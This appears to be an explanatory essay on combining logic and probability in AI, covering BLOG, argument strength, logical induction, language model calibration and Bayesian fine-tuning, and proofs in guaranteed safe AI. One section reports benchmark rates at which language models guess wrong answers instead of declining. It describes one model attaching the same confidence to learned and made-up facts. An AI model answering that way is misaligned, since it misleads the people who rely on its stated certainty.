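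Russell prefers languages that extend Bayesian networks with the objects and relations of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". He estimates that this logic can state the rules of chess in about one page, while a logic without "all" and "some" would need 100,000 pages. Russell and colleagues' language BLOG also allows possible worlds to contain different numbers of objects, so a program can infer that an object exists. In 2002 the citation database CiteSeer listed over 120 distinct books by Russell and Peter Norvig because it treated differently written citations of the same book as separate books. A BLOG-style model that inferred which citations refer to the same paper had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's.

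Russell's best evidence comes from seismic monitoring. The body that monitors compliance with the treaty banning nuclear tests must find seismic events in noisy signals from stations around the world. Of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, its automated bulletin missed 27.4%, while a program using an open-ended model of this kind missed 11.1%. However, the program needed a specially written algorithm, and in 2015 Russell still thought general-purpose calculation in these languages was too slow.

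These models solve part of the problem of missing hypotheses. A program can infer an earthquake that nobody has listed because its designer has specified what earthquakes are and how often they happen, but it cannot infer a new kind of object in the same way.

### Arguments that carry probabilities

An argument can also have a probability if some of its premises do. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* (Straßer and Michajlova, 2023) develops an earlier theory by Rolf Haenni and illustrates it with an example about two conferences. In the example, experts put the probability of a COVID wave in autumn at 0.7.

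- The first conference will be hybrid, partly online, if there is a wave. If there isn't, the organisers will decide on other grounds, and nobody knows how.
- The second conference will be hybrid if there is a wave, and only then.

For each conference there is an argument that it will be hybrid, and both arguments rest on the same premise, which has a probability of 0.7. But the probability that the conference will be hybrid is at least 0.7 for the first and exactly 0.7 for the second.

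| | Support for "hybrid" | Support for "not hybrid" | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conference | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second conference | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Straßer and Michajlova think the argument about the first conference is stronger, because nothing supports the opposite conclusion. A program that stored only "0.7" for each argument would not record this difference.

The support for a claim is the total weight of the worlds in which some argument for it has true premises, so a program has to combine overlapping arguments just as ProbLog combines overlapping proofs. The two systems differ when a claim has no proof. ProbLog would treat the first conference as not hybrid whenever there is no wave, so it would give "hybrid" a probability of exactly 0.7. The argument-based system leaves the remaining 0.3 uncommitted, as a belief function does.

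Straßer and Michajlova warn against accepting every argument above some threshold, because the accepted conclusions may contradict each other, as in the lottery paradox. They instead use Dung's method to select sets of arguments that defend themselves against attack.

### Does probability extend logic?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes regarded probability theory as an extension of logic. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), he says the title means only that we apply the product and sum rules to whatever statements interest us, including statements about a single case. We can, for example, infer clouds from the sound of raindrops on a window, although the sound doesn't cause the clouds. Jaynes mocked a program that offered its users seven rules for combining confidence in two statements, since probability has only one. In his later book he called the rules of probability the only consistent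 rules for inference of any kind, relying on Cox's theorem.

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, disputes this in *Probability theory does not extend logic*. Probability extends the logic of "and", "or" and "not", he argues, but that logic treats each statement as a sealed unit. Take the standard syllogism:

1. All men are mortal.
2. Socrates is a man.
3. So Socrates is mortal.

If we call the three statements a, b and c, the rules of probability allow a and b to have probability 1 while c has probability 0, because nothing in the letters shows that b and c are about the same man. Jaynes could add a premise that a and b together imply c, which would make c certain. But he would need another such premise for Plato and for every other man, and the word "all" is meant to avoid that. Chapman's point also holds for relations between several things. "If you are in a dark cave, a monster will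 probably eat you" involves a person, a cave and a monster, and the reader of P(eaten | dark) has to keep track of them without help from the notation.

First-order probabilistic languages join the two by assigning probabilities to possible worlds that contain objects. The logician Haim Gaifman defined probabilities over such worlds in 1964. In any world where all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal, so if the first two statements are certain, the third must be too. The alarm program also handles "some" and "all". When the alarm sounds, the probability that somebody hears it is 0.92, and the probability that everybody does is 0.48.

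Chapman knows that people have combined the two systems, but says that nobody can yet mix them freely. He asks what it would mean to give a probability of 0.8 to the statement "any snark has a 0.4 probability of being a boojum". That statement leaves open what we should believe about a snark in the other 0.2 of cases. In the languages Russell favours, the proportion of boojums is an unknown quantity, like the bias of Cheeseman's loaded die, and the designer has to specify what other values it might take. If the only alternative is 0.9, a new snark is a boojum with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. If the first snark we see is a boojum, the probability for the next rises to 0.58. So Chapman's formula has a clear meaning, but only as part of a complete model.

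Around 1990 Halpern and Fahiem Bacchus built logics in which "all", "some" and probabilities can appear together. Russell points out that a collection of such formulas usually leaves many probability models possible, as Nilsson's two statements did. This makes it hard to write a complete model as a list of separate formulas. Chapman is right that the product and sum rules don't contain the logic of objects, but the rules and that logic work well together when a program specifies a single model.

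### Statements nobody has proved

Possible worlds also make it hard to represent uncertainty about mathematics. If statement B follows from statement A, B is true in every world where A is true, so B must be at least as probable as A. A coherent agent must therefore recognize every consequence of what it believes, however hard the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

People make logical mistakes even on short problems. *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) discusses a well-known puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Over 80% of people get it wrong, and most of them say we can't tell. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at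 her.

Unproved mathematical statements are harder cases. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The statement means roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. If it follows from the axioms of mathematics, it is true in every world where they hold, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must give it probability 1. If its negation follows, the agent must give it 0. A probability of 0.95 is coherent only if the axioms leave the question open, and people who say 0.95 don't usually mean that.

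Baldi and Hosni propose limiting how many nested suppositions an agent may make. An agent allowed none can't solve the puzzle, but one allowed to suppose first that Anne is married and then that she isn't can. With a fixed limit and some further restrictions, the calculations stay manageable. The resulting degrees of belief need not add up like probabilities, but they approach probabilities as the limit rises. This describes an agent that hasn't yet thought far enough, but it gives little help in judging an unproved statement from experience with similar ones.

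### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this question with an imaginary market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Its price is the reasoner's degree of belief, so a price of 95 cents means 0.95. Prices change every day, while a separate process slowly produces proofs.

A Dutch book argument would require that no bookmaker can ever set up a sure profit. That is too strict here, because a bookmaker who already had a proof could always profit from a reasoner without one. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no trader who uses a reasonably fast method, and who risks only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits over time. (Fast means that the computing time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.)

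If the prices of a statement and its opposite both stayed at 0.6, a trader could repeat the bookmaker's trick with the two rain tickets every day and gain 20 cents each time. The condition rules this out, so the two prices must eventually add up to 1. The condition also affects a long series of true statements in which each takes twice as long to prove as the one before. If their prices stayed at 0.5, a trader who had noticed the pattern could keep buying and collect as the proofs arrived. The prices must therefore approach 1, often long before the proofs arrive.

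Where no pattern is available, the prices settle at the right frequencies. For example, a reasoner that can't calculate a distant digit of π should assign a probability of about 0.1 to that digit being 7. Andrew Critch, one of Garrabrant's collaborators, gave an example of how such a probability can change with more thought. Asked whether the tenth digit of √10 is 7, a reasoner might say 10% after a minute, 1% after a day, and eventually 0%.

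Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the condition. It keeps a growing list of trading strategies, limits how much each can lose, and each day searches for prices at which together they could gain almost nothing. They prove that the algorithm learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that such a reasoner comes to trust its own reasoning.

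In return, logical induction gives up coherence on any particular day. A statement might cost 70 cents today and its negation 50, so long as such gaps eventually disappear. The guarantee also has no deadline. If the first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, the reasoner would still meet the condition, because it would lose only a finite amount. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where the work was done, calls it "computable (though inefficient)" in its announcement, *New paper* (2016). Logical induction thus shows how a degree of belief of 0.95 in P ≠ NP could be reasonable, but in practice such a number still has to come from a mathematician.

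## How should a reliable reasoning system use both today?

People now ask language models for probabilities too. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, and then to follow instructions. If someone asks it whether P ≠ NP, or whether a patient has an ulcer, it will write out reasons and, on request, put a percentage on its answer. It produces both the reasons Fox wanted from programs and the probabilities Lindley wanted, but its reasons can be fluent and wrong, and its percentages may not match how often it is right.

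### How often models guess

A model's percentage estimates are useful to other people only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely are true. Calibration matters most near the limits of the model's knowledge, where it has to choose between answering and declining to answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of declining, using factual questions on a broad range of topics. It counts only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Knowing more doesn't stop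 a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra gets more of these questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it still guesses on most of the rest.

The firm also publishes a score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, with 0 meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. The two Gemini models' scores fit the simplest such rule, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If the same rule holds for Claude Opus 5.5, its score of 48 and its rate of 50% determine the last row of this table.

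| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

If we score answers as we did for the two liver programs, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −c for a wrong one, Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if c is below about 0.6. It is therefore better suited to a quiz than to a hospital, where wrong answers do more harm.

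Guessing is sometimes the right choice. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses four times as much, the threshold is 80%. Either way, the model needs a trustworthy p, which the guessing rate doesn't measure. A model that attached "60%" to each doubtful answer, and was right on 60% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, yet all its errors would count as guesses. A model is dangerous when it attaches the same "95%" to facts it has learned well and to facts it is making up, because readers can't tell them apart.

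### Good updating from a bad prior

Language models' errors in reasoning about probability come partly from their priors. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues showed language models the results of biased coin tosses and examined what they predicted next. The models often began with a biased prior but then broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of their remaining error came from the prior.

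A bad prior about a coin matters less as the tosses add up. Suppose a model starts out expecting 70% heads, as firmly as if it had already seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. After 90 tosses of a fair coin with 45 heads, its estimate is (7 + 45) / (10 + 90), or 0.52. After only two tosses, one of each, it is 8/12, or 0.67. A doctor's question about one patient is much closer to the two-toss case, because there is little data to correct a bad prior.

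Ordinary language models also depart from Bayes' rule in a way that more evidence doesn't fix. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, but *Everything Is Prediction*, a Bayesian review of machine learning, notes that the order of the examples in a prompt changes a model's predictions. MYCIN's original definition of a certainty factor had the same problem.

### Teaching a model to update

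If language models update poorly, one remedy is to train them on examples of good updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using an imaginary travel agent and a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, the agent recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then finds out which one the customer wanted. The agent is not told the customer's preferences. For each feature, the customer may strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference, which makes 624 kinds of customer.

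With so few kinds of customer, an ordinary program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 as equally probable and drops those that don't fit the customer's choices. After one round it picks the right flight 58% of the time, and after five rounds 81%. The language models hardly improved from round to round, even when they were asked to reason step by step or given 30 rounds. Human volunteers, who served a subset of the customers, improved from 39% to 47%.

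Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further in two ways. Some copies learned from conversations in which the agent always recommended the flight the customer wanted. Others learned from conversations with the exact Bayesian program, including its mistakes.

| Right after five rounds | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
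| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A model learns better from the Bayesian program's guesses than from right answers, because the right answer can depend on preferences that the evidence doesn't reveal. Suppose that, among customers who have made the same choices so far, 60% will want flight 1 next, 30% flight 2 and 10% flight 3. In 40% of cases, training on right answers then steers the model towards flight 2 or 3, although nothing it has seen distinguishes those customers from the rest. The Bayesian program recommends flight 1 every time, which is the best use of the evidence.

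The skill carried over to other tasks. Without any training on hotels, the Gemma model taught by the Bayesian program recommended the right hotel 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the copy trained on right answers and 37% for the original. When the models recommended real products from an online shop, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. An exact Bayesian program for the shop would be hard to write because shoppers may want too many different things.

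The 500 real people whom Qiu and colleagues recruited as customers were harder to predict, because they did not always choose the flights that fitted their stated preferences. The taught models did better with them than the exact program, probably because the program drops any set of preferences that doesn't fit a customer's choices. If a woman who prefers cheap flights once picks an expensive one by mistake, this rule can eliminate her true preferences, just as Pathfinder's zeros could eliminate the right disease. A designer could fix this by giving careless choices a small probability.

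Qiu and colleagues trained small models, and even the strongest models they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are several generations old. The low starting scores are therefore weak evidence about current models, and this experiment doesn't show how much a large current model would gain.

### Does the model hold the beliefs it acts on?

Savage's theorem shows that any sufficiently orderly choices match some set of probabilities, so a model could choose like a Bayesian without calculating like one. To find out whether models do calculate that way, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models from the same experiment, mainly the Gemma ones.

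In the behavioural tests, the model taught by the Bayesian program made the same recommendation as that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model that had learned from right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, so further training seems to have removed the sensitivity to order, at least for this task. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. For the other model the figures were 48% and 26%, so its errors were more haphazard.

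Next the researchers fitted a simple formula to try to read the models' beliefs about the customer from their internal activity. In both trained models the beliefs became readable in the middle layers, and the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs were closer to what Bayes' rule gives. When the researchers inserted a different belief in those layers, the Bayesian-taught model's recommendations shifted in the expected direction, but only partly.

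Finally, they applied an exact decision rule to each model's beliefs. The Bayesian-taught model was already recommending flights about as well as its beliefs allowed, but the other model wasn't using all the information in its beliefs. Giving it the Bayesian-taught model's better beliefs improved its recommendations, but not to that model's level, so the two kinds of training had also produced different ways of turning beliefs into choices.

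This is good evidence that a language model can hold something like degrees of belief and act on them. But those beliefs may not be well calibrated, because the models put more probability on their chosen flight than the exact program did. The beliefs are also only as good as the teacher's prior, which a person had to choose.

### Letting a solver do the calculation

A different design leaves the calculation to an ordinary program. Qiu and colleagues tried a simple version. The simulated customer asked the model questions, such as how much she cares about price on a scale from 1 to 5, and an exact rule turned the answers into a recommendation. This generally worked better than asking the model for a recommendation directly.

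The language model can also write the probability model. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) starts from an informal description of a problem and has a language model write many formal models of it. A solver runs approximate Bayesian inference on each one, and the method returns a weighted average of the results. By Bayes' rule, a formal model gets more weight the more often the language model writes it and the more probable it made the observed data.

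Davis's photographs of priests are an example of how the weighting can work. Suppose the language model writes each of three models equally often, and all 11 photographs show men.

| Formal model | Probability it gave to 11 men | Weight | Posterior probability that all priests are men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for all men, 0.1 for all women, the rest spread evenly | 1/6 | 66.5% | 0.60 |
| Every proportion equally probable | 1/12 | 33.3% | Almost 0 |
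| Each priest an independent coin toss | 1/2,048 | 0.2% | 0 |

The average is 0.40. The data have almost ruled out the coin-toss model, which is absurd for priests, and would have done so even if nobody had noticed the absurdity.

But for babies born in Brazil, the coin-toss model is the right one, and the same weighting would wrongly eliminate it after 11 boys. The method then depends on the language model's knowledge of how babies differ from priests. Suppose the language model writes the coin-toss model 999 times in 1,000 and the first model once. After 11 photographs of boys, the average probability that all 5 million babies are boys comes to about 15%. Eleven boys in a row are unusual, but no sensible person would put the probability that high. The solver's arithmetic is right each time, and the absurd result comes entirely from one badly chosen model in a thousand.

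Logic solvers have the same weakness when the translation into logic is wrong. *What Follows from all that Data?* (Hosni and Landes, 2025) discusses a well-known example. The argument is that Harold is a member of the US Congress, and a US citizen is most probably not a member of Congress, so Harold is probably not a US citizen. The conclusion is false because only citizens can sit in Congress. If a language model translates the second premise as the exact rule "if citizen, then not a member", a solver will produce a valid proof that Harold is not a citizen.

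Bayes' rule avoids the trap by comparing how probable membership of Congress is for citizens and for non-citizens. It is very improbable for a citizen but impossible for anyone else, so Harold's membership makes it certain that he is a citizen. Hosni and Landes show that a logic of defaults can avoid the trap too, since its natural conclusion is that Harold is not a typical citizen.

Tammet designed the prover GK partly for collections of facts that mix curated statements with ones a program extracted or generated. GK can handle uncertain exceptions to a rule. Suppose birds fly unless something shows otherwise, Tweety and Robin are birds, and a source claims with confidence 0.9 that Tweety does not fly. GK concludes that Robin flies, and reports support of 0.1 for Tweety flying and 0.9 against.

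Two of Tammet's warnings matter especially for statements that a language model supplies. Their confidence values may be uncalibrated, and GK does not calibrate them. Also, if the same uncertain statement appears twice, GK treats it as two sources, so whoever enters the statements must remove duplicates. A language model can easily produce the same claim in two wordings.

### Models that argue for and against

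Researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere also revived Fox's own design in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024). *MArgE* (2025), a later paper that builds on their method, describes how it works. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, then arguments for and against those, until it has a tree with the claim at the root. Each argument has a starting score. A fixed formula then calculates the strength of every argument from the ones that support or attack it, and the system calls the claim true if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5.

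DF-QuAD, one of several formulas in use, combines the strengths of all the supporting arguments as x + y − xy and does the same for the attacking ones. If the attacks are stronger, the claim loses a fraction of its starting score equal to the difference. If the supports are stronger, the claim's score rises by that fraction of its distance to 1.

Suppose the claim is that the 20-year-old patient has an ulcer, with a starting score of 0.5. The model gives her pain after meals a strength of 0.6 as an argument for the claim, and her age a strength of 0.8 as an argument against it. It then writes a second argument for the claim, that eating brings on the pain, also with a strength of 0.6.

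| Arguments | Support | Attack | Final strength | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain after meals; her age | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | False |
| The same, plus "eating brings the pain on" | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.52 | True |

The added argument only rewords the old one, yet it reverses the verdict. MYCIN used the same formula to combine two favourable rules, with the same assumption that they were independent. A starting score of 0.5 also doesn't account for how rare ulcers are at age 20.

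In return, the design lets people object to specific parts of the reasoning. A doctor who reads the tree can see that the two supporting arguments are the same, remove one, and see the verdict change back. She couldn't do this if she were given only "52%". She also couldn't do it reliably with an ordinary written explanation from a language model, because nothing ensures that the explanation is what produced the answer. The argument tree does ensure this, because the formula computes the verdict from the arguments and their scores, though the arguments and scores themselves may still be bad.

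*MArgE* merges trees from several language models into one, which could add reasons that a single model would miss. But models trained on much the same text will often give the same reasons, so such a system needs a way to recognise repeated reasons as one, as with the newspaper and radio reports that shared a source in D'Ambrosio's program.

### What a proof settles

When a language model writes a proof in a formal language, nobody needs to know how reliable the model is, because a small program can check each step and reject a wrong proof. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found.

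Testing can't offer the same assurance as a proof. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs would still pass 1,000 random tests about 5% of the time, and an attacker looks for inputs that fail rather than choosing them at random. A proof covers every input within its scope, however unlikely, so for this purpose it is better than any statement about how often the program fails.

The proof covers only what its statement mentions, though. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. It also does not show that the library calculates the right answer, because a program can return a wrong one without a memory error.

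Stating the right property is hard. Suppose a designer proves that a prescribing program never recommends more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day.

- A program that never recommends any paracetamol satisfies the property.
- So does one that recommends 4 grams to a patient whose liver is failing.
- So does one that ignores the paracetamol in a cold remedy she is already taking.

The designer can add a condition for each of these once somebody has thought of it. This is again the problem of the missing hypothesis, and a checker can't catch it because all three programs have valid proofs. A valid proof removes uncertainty about the reasoning but not about the premises or the choice of property.

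### Guarantees about an uncertain world

Some researchers want to extend such proofs from software to its effects. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Where the world is uncertain, the model can be probabilistic, and the proof then sets an upper limit on the probability of harm.

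Imagine a pump that gives a patient a drug 1,000 times. The model says that each dose, as the software controls it, does serious harm with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Adding the probabilities gives at most 1% for all 1,000 doses, whether or not the doses are independent, and a checker can confirm this. But suppose the engineers think there is a 2% chance that the model itself is badly wrong, for instance because it omits an interaction with another drug. In that case the proof promises nothing, so the overall limit is

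0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

Making the proved limit ten times stricter, at 0.1%, lowers the total only to about 2.1%. Beyond a certain point, effort should therefore go into the model. The 2% figure is a degree of belief and does not come from a proof.

Critics think this doubt will usually dominate. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that for the physical world we can expect at best guarantees about rough approximations of its behavior. The objection is strongest for an AI system that acts on whole economies or human bodies, because nobody has a model of either that deserves 98% confidence. It is much weaker for a pump, or for a software library whose environment is a chip with a published specification.

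Arguments can record doubts about a model. In *Safe and Sound* (2000), Fox and Subrata Das called for medical software that reasons explicitly about safety, so that its grounds for thinking an action safe can be challenged. For the paracetamol program, the argument might be that 4 grams is safe because it is within the limit for adults. A blood test showing liver damage would undercut this argument, and the program should then withdraw its recommendation, even though its proof about the 4-gram limit is still valid. The argument shows which doubt has arisen but not how probable that doubt was to begin with, so it can't replace the 2%.

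### Matching methods to conditions

A language model can help with any of these methods by drafting the network, the rules or the arguments. Which method to use still depends on what is known about the problem, and the evidence for these choices ranges from proofs to a single trial.

| Condition | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies are known from similar cases | A Bayesian network with the local base rate | Training on local records greatly improved the network's results on the Warsaw liver patients |
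| Numbers are missing | Rough guesses at priors and likelihood ratios, never exactly zero | Large random errors did only modest harm in Henrion's simulations, but wrong zeros misled Pathfinder |
| Rules have exceptions | Default rules, with confidences where someone can supply them | Geffner proved that defaults and near-certain probabilities support the same conclusions; in a worked example, Tammet's prover also handles an uncertain exception |
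| Sources conflict | Bayes' rule if their reliability is known; otherwise separate arguments for and against | In worked examples, Bayes' rule shows which witness to believe, and Tammet's prover identifies the disputed premise |
| People must understand and act on the result | A recommendation with reasons, derived from a probability model | Doctors decided better with RAGs than with numerical risks, though perhaps because it also told them what to do |
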